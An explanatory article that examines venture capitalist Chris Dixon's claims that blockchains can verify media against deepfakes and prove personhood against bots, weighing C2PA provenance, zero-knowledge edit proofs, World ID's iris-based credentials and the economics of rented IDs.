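# Chris Dixon on using blockchains to verify media and prove that people are human

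## What Dixon proposes and the tools it relies on

Chris Dixon is a venture capitalist who founded a16z crypto, the arm of the Silicon Valley firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that invests in blockchain companies. In his book *Read Write Own*, published in January 2024, he argues that blockchains can return control of the internet to its users.

Among other problems, Dixon applies that argument to deepfakes (video, images or audio made or altered with AI to pass for genuine recordings) and to bots that pass for people. In both cases, he thinks people will soon be unable to trust their eyes and ears and should check cryptographic records instead.

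Dixon's proposals cover two tasks. The first is to find out who made a recording, when, and whether anyone has changed it since. The second is to find out whether an account belongs to one human, rather than to a program or to someone running many accounts. Solving one does not solve the other, since a verified human can upload a deepfake and a bot can repost a genuine photograph. Dixon often mentions the two together, and the same few tools serve both.

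### A newspaper signs a photograph

Suppose a newspaper publishes a reporter's photo of a flooded street and wants readers to be able to check whether a copy they find online matches it. The newspaper first computes the file's hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint whatever the file's size. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint as the original.

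The newspaper then uses a pair of matching keys, one secret and one public. It combines the secret key with the hash to produce a digital signature, which it sends with the picture. A reader's software computes the hash of the copy it has received and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file; if it fails, either the file has changed or somebody else signed it. The reader still needs some reason to believe that the public key is the newspaper's. The newspaper can post the key on its website, or a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches that a key belongs to a given person, company or device) can confirm whose it is.

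The example so far doesn't use a blockchain. An online essay, *Countering AI disinformation and deep fakes with digital signatures*, proposes only that news publishers sign their original photos, videos and stories, and that web browsers check the signatures automatically. According to the essay, the only thing missing is an agreed standard for encoding the signatures.

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, which add to it by agreed rules so that no single party can quietly rewrite it. New entries go into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the block before. Anyone who altered an old entry would break every later link, and the other computers would reject the altered version. The newspaper can put the photograph's hash into this record and keep the picture itself on its own servers. That entry shows that the file existed by a certain time. If a politician claims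 a year later that the newspaper has swapped the picture for a more dramatic one, anyone can hash the newspaper's current copy and compare the result with the old entry.

The last tool is the attestation, a signed statement by a named party. For example, the newspaper might state that its own reporter took the picture that has this hash, on that street, on 3 May. Starling Lab (2024), a research group at Stanford, recommends such attestations along with hashes and other elements of blockchain technology. Readers would choose which news organisations and researchers to trust and check what they have attested about a photo, instead of assuming it is real until someone proves it fake, as readers tend to do today.

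The method in this example depends on whether the signer can be trusted. A forger can hash, sign and register coverage of an invented flood as easily as the newspaper can register coverage of a real one, and the record of the fake will last just as long.

For the other task, proof of personhood, an issuer checks that an applicant is human and has not enrolled before, then signs a statement saying so. The applicant can use this statement at other services. Unlike proof of identity, it ideally reveals only that a unique human is behind the account, not who that person is.

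### The book and the interviews around it

The fifth and final part of Dixon's *Read Write Own* covers seven "promising applications". The last is deepfakes, in a section of about four pages titled "Deepfakes: Moving Beyond the Turing Test". In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The critic Molly White, in her Citation Needed review *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*, lists preventing misinformation from deepfakes or other forgery among the uses for blockchains that Dixon gives in the book.

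Dixon was more explicit in an interview about the book for McKinsey's *Author Talks*. Asked why regulation could not make up for the internet's lack of an effective reputation system, he said regulation had a role but worried that costly rules favour large companies. He thought the European privacy law GDPR had helped Facebook and Google because they had thousands of employees to handle compliance. He preferred to solve many of these problems with more technology, and gave bots and deepfakes as an example. The best solution, he said, would be a cryptographic guarantee that somebody is a real person, that they are who they claim to be, and that a piece of media came from its claimed source.

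Those are different guarantees. The newspaper's signature can supply the second and third, once readers trust its key, but not the first, since software can hold a secret key as well as a person can. Dixon called the whole package a natural fit for blockchains, arguing that they offer proof "that something is what it says it is" and a complete audit trail. The claim of proof is too strong, because signatures and onchain records can show who vouched for a file and when, but not that the street was under water. The audit trail is a better argument, although it covers only the steps that somebody chose to record.

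Dixon put his case most strongly in The Network State Podcast's *Chris Dixon on Read Write Own* (2024), dated 28 January, two days before the book came out. The host, Balaji Srinivasan, a former colleague at a16z, said that AI makes everything fake and that crypto can make it real again through cryptographic signing. Dixon agreed that this was the answer to deepfakes, counterfeit persons and proof of personhood, then called it "the only answer".

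Dixon said the people who built the internet left out some basic services, including payments, reputation systems and a digital identity that users control. When nobody provides such a service as a public good, a company builds a private one. The open web had no way of ranking websites, for example, so Google built one and made a fortune from it. Dixon sees proof of personhood as the next gap. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, "don't work anymore". Reading an email closely will no longer expose a phishing attempt, and a familiar voice on a recording will no longer show who is speaking. Dixon expected someone to fill the gap because the world won't put up with constant fraud. He thought it would be either a company like Facebook or a shared community service that belongs to the open internet, and he wanted people to start building the community service before a company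 filled the gap.

This is mostly an argument about who should be in control. Dixon would object to a company like Facebook owning the check for humans even if it were perfectly accurate. The argument also doesn't show why the check should use a blockchain, since a public good doesn't have to be one. Dixon admires email and the web, which are open systems that don't run on blockchains.

His account of RSS, earlier in the same podcast, comes closest to supplying the step. RSS is an open standard for following websites, and in Dixon's telling it was a serious rival to Facebook and Twitter until about 2008. One of its weaknesses was that it had nowhere to store usernames. A newcomer had to buy a domain for about eight dollars and set it up, while a Twitter user could get a name with one click. Developers at the time debated whether a nonprofit should hold the data. Dixon said they needed a database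 that the community owned, such as a blockchain. The reasoning extends fairly naturally to personhood, because a system that admits each human only once has to keep some record of who has enrolled. But it is harder than Dixon made it sound to decide whether that record requires a blockchain or could be kept by a nonprofit like the one the RSS developers had in mind.

### The op-ed of December 2024

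Dixon's fullest short statement of his proposal is an op-ed, *Blockchain innovation will put an AI-powered internet back into users' hands*, which *Wired UK* published on 11 December 2024. It draws on the ideas of the book. Dixon predicted that a flood of deepfakes and bots would make people doubt what is real online, then discussed identity and content in turn.

Dixon treats identity as something a person can own. People can sign a statement confirming that they are who they say they are, and could then use the same identity on many different sites "without relying on third parties". He also thought that putting identities on a blockchain could make it easier to tell real people from bots and impostors. Dixon expected more "proof of humanity" in the coming years because of recent advances in technology, which he did not name.

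The phrase about third parties is true only once a person holds a credential. They may then be able to take it from site to site without asking a company's permission. But someone has to check a passport, a face or an iris before issuing the credential, because a bot can also generate a pair of keys and sign statements with them. Whoever does this check is a third party, even if the result is put on a blockchain.

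On content, Dixon's claim is that blockchains can store a unique digital fingerprint when somebody creates a video, photo or audio recording. Any later change to the content alters the fingerprint, which makes tampering easy to detect. (Dixon switches to the word "signature" halfway through this explanation, but the thing that changes with the content is the hash. The distinction matters because a hash identifies a file and tells nobody who made it.)

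The method works best in a case like the newspaper's, where a registered original exists and someone is passing off an altered copy. It helps much less against a deepfake generated from scratch, because there is no original to compare it with. A search of the blockchain for the deepfake's hash finds no entry, but the same is true of nearly every authentic photograph. A missing entry will help identify fakes only if registration becomes routine.

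Dixon ends the passage by saying that blockchains can store metadata, such as the time and place of a recording, and verify attestations "from trusted sources". He presents this as a further safeguard, but the newspaper example depends mostly on it, because a reader who has never seen the flooded street can rely only on the word of somebody who was there.

### World, stablecoins and a16z Frontier

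Two months later, Dixon applied the personhood claim to a particular product, World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded and in which a16z has invested. He discussed it with David George, a general partner at a16z, in *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z's Chris Dixon* (George and Dixon, 2025), a conversation the firm posted on 20 February 2025. Dixon said that AI can now imitate humans, so people need a way to prove that they are human, and that the best way is "cryptographically using a blockchain". World first enrolled people by scanning their irises and has since added other methods, including passports. Those who enrol receive a cryptographic proof on a blockchain, which they can use with various services.

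His example was again the CAPTCHA. He said the puzzles have become so complicated that they may stop humans and no longer stop AI. A website could instead ask for the cryptographic proof and add further checks. Dixon did not explain why an ordinary signed credential, without a blockchain, would do this worse. The only advantage he mentioned alongside the claim was World's system of incentives for signing up. This fits his later point that new networks are of little use while they have few members and that crypto can reward people for joining early.

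Dixon also described Story Protocol, a service that lets the maker of an image, video or piece of music register it on a blockchain with terms of use, such as allowing anyone to remix it in return for 10% of the revenue. This record of rights helps creators get paid but does little to help viewers judge whether a video is genuine.

The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Dixon on 26 March 2025 for Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet* (2025). Cowen said that nobody had urged him to try a new decentralised service in at least five years. Dixon answered that blockchains were succeeding "mostly in financial applications". His main evidence was stablecoins, digital tokens backed by dollars or other assets that their issuers hold. He put the previous month's stablecoin transactions at $3.5 trillion, citing a Visa dashboard. He conceded that it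 might be too late for a better-designed social network to win, because everybody's friends are already on other networks.

Neither deepfakes nor proof of personhood came up in that conversation. The closest topic was invoice fraud, in which a criminal sends a bill with a false payment address. Dixon spoke favorably of how the payments company Stripe handles this, by checking the address against a list of approved ones in its own database. He likened this to a reputation network. Stripe is a private company, and it fills one of the gaps he had described to Srinivasan, and apparently does so well.

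On 22 October 2026, Dixon announced in *a16z Frontier* (cdixon, 2026) that a16z crypto was taking that name. Its new fund would back startups working on many kinds of new technology, including crypto. Dixon described the change as an expansion and promised to keep investing in crypto. He expects blockchains to play "a significant role" in the coming wave of AI products, and he listed as uses fast and cheap payments, stablecoins, transactions between machines, and help starting new networks.

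Dixon doesn't mention deepfakes or proof of personhood in the post. This is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because he was describing what a fund will invest in, said his examples were "not boundaries", and withdrew none of his earlier claims.

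## Checking where a photo, video or recording came from

Dixon's warning that people can no longer trust their eyes holds up well for short videos. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven recent video models to generate 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking in public, and collected 271 real clips. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched a sample without sound. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. They did worst against a model that continued a video from a real first frame, calling 25.2% of its clips fake. They also called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they could not really tell this model's clips from real ones.

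Detection software did little better. The same researchers tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, scoring each on how well it ranked fakes above real clips, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. The best scored 69.7, and six scored between 44 and 57. Newer training data helped, but unevenly. After retraining on clips from one open-source model, the best detector scored above 93 on clips from three commercial models and about 70 on those from a fourth. Retraining on a different model's clips lowered its average.

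*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, and the commercial ones had the best median result. But no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes from social media in 2024, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues speculate that proprietary detectors could be right about 95% of the time if the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool them. They also worry that people will trust a good detector more, so its remaining mistakes will do more damage.

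The best argument for checking where a file came from, instead of how it looks, is that making a fake more realistic does not help anyone forge a signature.

### From the camera to the viewer

A reporter's video of the flooded street would go through the same steps as the newspaper's photograph. Ideally, the camera hashes the video as soon as the file exists and signs the hash together with metadata, such as the time and place of filming. Dixon's op-ed uses "signature" to mean the hash and leaves out the signing step, but without that step viewers could not tell whose key was used to vouch for the metadata. People who know something about the video, such as the editor who sent the reporter there, can then add attestations that refer to it by its hash.

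The registration time in the shared record can help show which of two versions came first. Starling Lab gives the example of two clips from *The Shining*, one with Jack Nicholson from 1980 and one with Jim Carrey from 2019. The older one is probably the original, since nobody can alter a film before it exists. But registration may happen long after filming, so a forger who finds an unregistered photo can alter it and register the altered version first.

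Scientific American's *A Few Thoughts about Deepfakes* suggests also establishing the earliest possible date by mixing the hash of a blockchain's latest block into the photo's hash. Nobody could have known the block's hash in advance, so the combined hash must have been made after the block. But someone could mix a new block's hash with an old photo's, so this dates the photo itself only if viewers can trust that the camera did the mixing at the moment of capture.

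C2PA, an industry standard that does not require a blockchain, puts the signed record in the file. The camera or editing program writes its claims about the file into a manifest, adds the file's hash, signs the manifest and attaches it. A checking program then verifies the signature, looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted certificates and compares the file's current hash with the one in the manifest.

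### Harmless edits

Any change to a file, even a harmless one, changes its hash. If a messaging app shrinks the flood video or a website recompresses it, the copy has a new hash. A viewer who sees that the hashes don't match can't tell whether the video only lost some sharpness or someone edited a person out of it.

C2PA handles edits by keeping a signed history of them. In an example from its implementation guidance, a newspaper's media desk crops a photojournalist's picture and darkens its edges. The editing program lists these changes in another manifest and signs the new file. Readers can trace the picture back to the camera, but they also have to trust the editing program. In *VerITAS*, Datta, Chen and Boneh consider this a major problem, partly because open-source editing programs typically have no way to protect a signing key.

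Another fix is a soft hash, which software computes from a simplified version of the picture so that minor changes to the picture don't change the hash. But different pictures can share a soft hash, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. They regard soft hashes as a tool for investigators that cannot give the public a firm answer.

Datta and colleagues at Stanford propose a way to verify an edited photo without trusting the editing program. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The newspaper keeps the original photo w and the camera's signature on it private. It publishes the edited photo x, the name of the edit f (such as a crop), and a proof that f(w) = x and that the camera's signature on w is valid. Readers have to trust only the camera, and they learn nothing about a face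 that the newspaper has blurred.

The hash is the difficult part, because the proof has to cover the hashing of the whole original, about 90 MB for a 30-megapixel photo. With SHA-256, this takes far too much computation. VerITAS has the camera use a different hash, built from linear operations that take less computation to prove. With it, Datta and colleagues could prove an edit in under an hour, for about $2.42 of rented computing. If the signer is a powerful computer, such as an AI company's server signing its own images, it can do more work in advance. The editor's proof then takes under five minutes and costs about $0.09. In both cases, a reader's browser checks the proof in about two seconds.

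VerITAS needs a server with a great deal of memory. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, redesigned the proof to run on a laptop with 36 GB, where VerITAS ran out of memory on photos larger than about 4 megapixels. They also tested two other systems, VIMz and TilesProof-MT. These are their results for cropping a 33-megapixel photo:

| System | Time to make the proof | Memory | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
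|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | 6.7 minutes | 27.4 GB | 63 seconds | 363 MB |
| TilesProof-MT | 30 minutes | 3.1 GB | 297 seconds | 129 KB |
| VIMz | 112 minutes | 9.4 GB | 0.5 seconds | 11 KB |

HyperVerITAS lets the newspaper make proofs fastest, but it is the worst option for readers, who would have to download a proof more than three times the size of the uncompressed photo. A newspaper makes each proof once and may have thousands of readers, so VIMz could be the better choice unless the news is urgent. For photos that only need cropping, *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) presents signatures that stay valid after a crop and are smaller and faster than one of the earlier zero-knowledge systems, though they do not allow scaling or blurring.

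All of these timings are for still photos, but Dixon's proposal also covers video, and one minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames. A proof shows only which edit the newspaper made, so a crop that removes the dry half of the street would pass.

### Lost records

A manifest inside a file is easy to lose. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that taking a screenshot or converting the file can remove it. The resulting file looks as if nobody ever signed it. One fix is an invisible watermark, a pattern of slight changes to the picture or sound that encodes a reference number. Software can use the number to find a stored copy of the manifest.

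Young and colleagues would present a recovered manifest to the public as reliable only if its hash matches the file. Under that rule, a watermark helps when a video has lost its manifest, but not when the platform has also recompressed the video, which changes its hash. Skilled attackers can also remove the watermark. Dixon's onchain record is stored separately, so removing a file's metadata does not affect it, but a viewer who searches for the hash of a recompressed video will find nothing.

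Platforms have often failed to show the labels they promised. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, published 516 posts over three weeks for an audit in October 2025 and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos it had made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

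Some of the failures came from companies using different metadata. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because those platforms did not read the field Meta had used to mark them.

The audits tested labels for AI-generated content, whereas Dixon wants records of genuine recordings. The audits are still relevant because C2PA manifests serve both purposes, so a platform that ignores or discards them also loses the camera's evidence.

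### Valid signatures on misleading pictures

A deepfake that a forger registers under their own key, like the invented flood, passes all of these checks. The viewer's only warning is the signer, who may be a stranger with no attestations from anyone who was there. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) complain in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that some promotional material has overstated what C2PA can do, since a file's history doesn't prove that its content is true.

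DeCenter (2024), a group at Princeton, describes a possible deterrent in which people who register claims present evidence, validators judge it, and economic incentives discourage false claims. This might reduce careless or mass registrations. But validators who never saw the street would have as much trouble judging the flood video as any other viewer, and the incentives would depend on their judgment.

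An attacker can also use an accurate signature to discredit a genuine photo. The attacker makes a trivial change to the photo in an AI tool, which correctly signs the result as modified with AI. A viewer who sees only an "AI" label may dismiss the whole picture. Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show a thumbnail of the original and mark the area that changed.

A forger can also point a signing camera at a screen, so that the camera signs a genuine recording of a deepfake. YouTube calls this "air-gapping" and says camera makers will keep developing ways to detect it. *Scoop*, a defence presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, uses a depth sensor to measure how far away things are and compares the result with the depth that appears in the picture. If the camera is filming a screen, the picture may show a street stretching into the distance while the sensor detects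 a flat surface.

### Compromised cameras and unreliable checks

In September 2025 Nikon suspended the C2PA signing service it had launched for its Z6 III camera the month before. The photographer Adam Horshack had found a security flaw, and he later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon told customers it would invalidate the certificates it had already issued. This was the right fix, but it also invalidated the credentials on honest customers' photos.

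Revoking the certificate did not fully work, either. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the available checking tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. Months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one tool still accepted the signature on an AI-generated image while another rejected it, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. C2PA makes the revocation check optional to protect privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues want the check to be compulsory, and they argue that published lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better than the online lookup that C2PA allows.

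They also found that an attacker can replace the trusted timestamp on a C2PA file without breaking the signature. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They then gave a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro a false location, and a checking tool displayed it without a warning. Google had left the location outside the protected part of the file, which C2PA allows so that people can remove private details later.

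*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) offers a better way to handle private locations. The photographer keeps the signed coordinates secret and proves only that they lie within a given distance of a public reference point. A newspaper could then show that a picture came from a flooded district without revealing exactly where the photographer stood.

Most of these faults are in C2PA's design, and its developers can fix them. Securing the device is harder. Young and colleagues point out that the owner of an ordinary computer can usually replace or modify any program on it, including the one that signs. Phones are easier to secure because Android and iOS can detect when an owner has removed the system's protections. For cameras, the report recommends secure enclaves, which are protected areas of the hardware that can hold the key and run the signing program. Putting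 the record on a blockchain would not make the device more secure, because the blockchain would also preserve signatures from compromised cameras.

### How many genuine videos carry a signature

Even if every camera and key were secure, viewers would still have to judge whether an unsigned video is genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 genuine videos and 100 fakes, and that no fake has a valid signature. Before any check, the chance that a randomly chosen video is fake is 100 in 1,100, or 9.1%.

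Now suppose that 30% of the genuine videos are signed. That leaves 700 genuine videos and 100 fakes unsigned, so an unsigned video is fake with probability 12.5%. The viewer learns very little from the missing signature. If 95% of the genuine videos are signed, only 50 genuine ones are unsigned, and the probability rises to 66.7%. For any signed share c, the probability is 100 / (100 + 1,000 × (1 − c)), which reaches 50% only when c is 90%.

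The method's usefulness for spotting fakes therefore depends on coverage. A valid signature helps at any level of coverage, because every signed video in this example is genuine. But most deepfakes will be unsigned, and a missing signature is almost no evidence that a video is fake until nearly everyone takes part.

A detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of video would flag 95 of the fakes and 50 of the genuine ones. A flagged video would then have a 65.5% chance of being fake, about the same as an unsigned video at 95% coverage. The detector wouldn't need cooperation from camera makers or platforms, but it would have to keep up with new generators, which the detectors in *DF26* failed to do.

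The signature also has to reach the viewer. If cameras sign 95% of genuine videos but platforms lose half of those signatures, only 47.5% of genuine videos reach viewers with a signature, and an unsigned video has a 16% probability of being fake. So platforms' handling of metadata matters about as much as the number of signing cameras. Actual coverage is still low. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no provenance information until C2PA becomes more common, and YouTube tells viewers that a missing "captured with a camera" label does not mean the video was altered.

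Coverage can be much higher within a small group. A newspaper can sign everything it publishes even if few others do. If a clip then has the newspaper's logo but no signature, and the newspaper's own site has no matching original, readers have good reason to be suspicious. A bystander who films police violence on an old phone has no such institution to vouch for the video. Young and colleagues warn that as signed media becomes common, people may grow more sceptical of recordings like that one, even when they are genuine.

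## Checking that an account belongs to one human

Viewers who can't find a signature on a bystander's video can still ask whether a person runs the account that posted it, and whether the same person runs the hundred other accounts sharing it. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one actor opens many accounts to pose as many people. Proof of personhood is meant to prevent this without making anyone give their name.

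### From the iris scan to the account

Suppose an online forum for flood victims wants to limit each person to one account and accepts World ID, the credential Dixon used as his example. A resident gets a World ID by visiting an Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs her irises. The Orb converts the picture into an iris code, a string of bits. Tools for Humanity, which developed the system, says the Orb holds her data only in temporary memory, puts an encrypted copy on her phone and then deletes its own.

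World accepts passports and other government documents, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) explains that they prove only attributes such as age or nationality. A quick phone check proves that somebody is present. The credential for being a unique person, which World calls Proof of Human, still requires an Orb. One likely reason a passport isn't enough is that some people legitimately hold two.

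World then has to find out whether the resident has enrolled before. Two pictures of the same eye never give exactly the same code, so the system counts how many bits differ between her code and each earlier one. If any earlier code differs from hers by less than a set threshold, the system treats her as already enrolled. Tools for Humanity used to run this check on a server, according to *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, WorldDAO's copy of an older World white paper. Whoever controlled that server could have copied everybody's iris codes.

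World now uses multi-party computation, in which several organisations do a calculation together without seeing the data. In a simplified version with two organisations, the system hides the number 7 by giving one of them 52 and the other 55. These add up to 107, which counts as 7 because the arithmetic wraps round after 100, like a clock after 12. The system picks the first number at random, so neither organisation can work out the 7 from its own share. Together they can use their shares to check whether two codes match, without learning anything else. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists the operators as the software company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs one of the computers, according to Biometric Update's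 *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. Residents still have to trust the operators not to pool their shares, because enough of them together could rebuild the codes.

If the resident is new, World adds her to its list of enrolled people and her phone receives the credential. When she opens an account on the forum, the phone computes a code called a nullifier:

N = F(credential, forum, "open an account")

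The function F is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The phone sends N with a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a credential belonging to someone on the list and computed N from it. The forum checks the proof and stores N, but doesn't learn which person on the list she is.

If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same N and the forum rejects the request. As Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking* explains, the same person doing the same action always produces the same nullifier, while a different action produces a different one. A dating site would therefore receive a code that it couldn't match with the forum's.

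World released World ID 4.0 in April 2026. An earlier World ID was tied to one device, so losing a phone was a serious problem. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes the new version as an account that works on several devices and lets its owner change keys and recover access. Each nullifier now works only once, so sites cannot use it as a permanent identifier for a visitor.

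About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to company figures in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Larger totals usually include people who have only downloaded the app. Biometric Update reported in February 2026 that World had nearly 40 million app users but just over 17 million verified humans. A year before the Axios report, the verified total was 12.35 million, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. World's goal is a billion, which would take more than 170 years to reach at the past year's pace. For now, a forum that required World ID would exclude nearly all of the people it is meant to serve.

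### Comparing each newcomer with everyone

World has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, whereas a phone that unlocks with its owner's face makes only one comparison, so even very rare errors add up for World. If, for illustration, the system wrongly matched two different people once in a billion comparisons, the chance of wrongly refusing a newcomer would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ, where n is the number of people enrolled. The last column assumes 50 million comparisons a second, the top speed that Crowdfund Insider gives for World's system.

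| People enrolled | Newcomers wrongly refused | Time to check one newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.0% | 0.2 seconds |
| 17.9 million | 1.8% | 0.4 seconds |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 2 seconds |
| 1 billion | 63% | 20 seconds |

To keep wrongful refusals at 1% with a billion people enrolled, the system would need an error rate a hundred times lower, about one in 100 billion. World could demand a closer match before refusing anyone, but it would miss more people who are enrolling twice. Using both eyes helps, because two strangers are much less likely to match on both.

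The computing needed also grows quickly. Enrolling a billion people one after another takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, or about 317 years at the current top speed, so World would need to spend money on many more machines. A wrongful refusal is a worse problem for the person refused, because they can't enroll with different irises.

### Raising the price of a fake account

Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of a16z crypto, argued in the firm's January 2025 newsletter, *The AI x crypto special edition*, that proof of personhood can make attacks more expensive again. AI has made convincing fakes much cheaper to produce, he wrote, but a unique ID is free for humans and "costly and difficult for AIs". The firm repeated the argument in *AI needs crypto*, which *a16z Crypto Blog Analysis*, a listing of its posts, dates to 3 February 2026. The firm argues that getting one World ID is fairly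 easy but getting a second is almost impossible.

But an attacker who can use other people's IDs doesn't need a second one of their own. Suppose an attacker wants 10,000 fake accounts on the flood forum. At 10 cents each, the accounts cost $1,000. If each account needs a World ID and people rent theirs out for $30, the accounts cost $300,000. (Both prices are illustrative.) Whether this stops the attacker depends on how much they make per account. A spammer who makes $5 per account would lose $250,000 instead of making a $49,000 profit, and would presumably give up. A fraudster who makes $50 per account would still make a $200,000 profit.

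Bans also start to work, because a spammer who loses an account tied to a rented ID has to find another person to rent from, instead of just opening another account for 10 cents.

The cost per account falls if the attacker uses the same IDs on many sites. With 20 sites, the attacker can use the 10,000 rented IDs to open 200,000 accounts for $1.50 per account. The sites can't easily warn each other about particular IDs because each site receives a different nullifier for the same person, which protects the resident's privacy.

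*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a long paper that Lazzarin co-wrote, gives an estimate of between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year for the underground market for registering accounts as of 2022. It also notes that bots can pay humans a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA. If people will solve a puzzle for that little, the guess of $30 for the use of an ID may be too high, at least in poor countries.

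Adler and colleagues expect limited supply to raise the price of a credential, because someone who has only one gives up more by selling it. That loss should grow as more services require a credential. Today, a person who uses none of those services loses almost nothing by selling theirs.

### Sold, rented and coerced IDs

The history of Idena, a blockchain project, suggests that such a market can grow even in a small system. Idena doesn't use biometrics. Its members all take a puzzle test at the same moment, so that nobody can take it twice, and those who pass earn tokens. It had several thousand members in April 2022. In *Compressed to 0* (2024), Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman found that organisers, whom they call puppeteers, paid real people to take the test and controlled what their accounts did.

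World would be harder to exploit this way because recruits have to visit an Orb. That raises the puppeteer's costs, but the puppeteer could still pay somebody who needs money to pass the check and hand over the result.

One defence is to let people recover an ID after selling it, so that buyers risk paying for an ID that stops working the next day. Adler and colleagues also recommend that credentials expire or that issuers regularly check who is using them. These measures do little against rentals, because the seller only has to cooperate for the minute it takes to open an account. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if sites let people verify as many accounts as they like.

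A better defence is to check the person again when they use the ID. In October 2026 Zoom and several financial companies, including Bain Capital and VanEck, adopted World's technology. Nusca (2026) explains in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that a participant in a Zoom call looks into their phone's camera, an app compares the picture with the encrypted record from the Orb, and a blue badge appears on the screen. An attacker would need the ID's owner to be available for each call. Repeating the check suits a bank approving a large transfer better than a forum where people post every few minutes.

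Coercion is harder to prevent. A trafficker or an abusive employer can make someone look into a camera as often as necessary. *The Orb's Eye*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, also warns that authoritarian governments could use control over Orbs to track people, and that hostile states could secretly acquire World IDs.

### Verified humans with AI agents

The resident can also let an AI program write all her posts. World ID shows that a unique person opened the account, but not who or what is writing the posts. According to Lazzarin's newsletter, proof of personhood would help people know they are "interacting with an actual person", which is more than the credential can show.

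World supports this kind of use. In March 2026 it announced AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents, according to signumgc's *Prevent Double Human*. The company prefers such delegation to be explicit. Dock's *Inside World ID*, a summary of a February 2026 talk, says one design goal is to keep people from casually passing the credential around.

This weakens the idea of a human internet, but most of the cost argument still holds. A forum can limit each person to one account, or ten posts a day, however many agents they run. According to EconoTimes, World similarly argues that agents can multiply while the number of humans is finite. Adler and colleagues made a similar case in 2024. If an agent misbehaves, the site can suspend the credential behind it, and the owner cannot simply send another. The limit won't help much where a single account can do serious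 harm, for example by impersonating a relative to ask for money.

### Trust in the Orb

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, examined these systems in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023). One of his main worries was that a manufacturer could hide a back door in its scanners and create as many fake humans as it liked, even if the rest of the system were perfectly decentralised. The zero-knowledge proofs would make the fakes hard to notice, because a site can't see which entry on the list a visitor is using.

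Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable". Tools for Humanity says on its own page only that much of the Orb is open source. Published designs don't prove that a particular Orb follows them. Adler and colleagues make this point about World, writing that publishing schematics increases transparency without fully resolving the problem. Independent inspections and several competing manufacturers would help more, since a dishonest manufacturer could then corrupt only part of the system.

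World also has a financial interest in its own growth. In July 2026 the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its WLD token to investors (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). Adler and colleagues warn that such tokens can complicate the relationship between an issuer and the people who hold its credentials.

People can change a leaked password, and version 4.0 lets them replace their keys, but they can't replace their irises. If iris codes leaked, anyone who later scanned the resident's eye could find out whether she had enrolled. Deleting the pictures and splitting the codes makes a leak much less likely, but its effects would be permanent.

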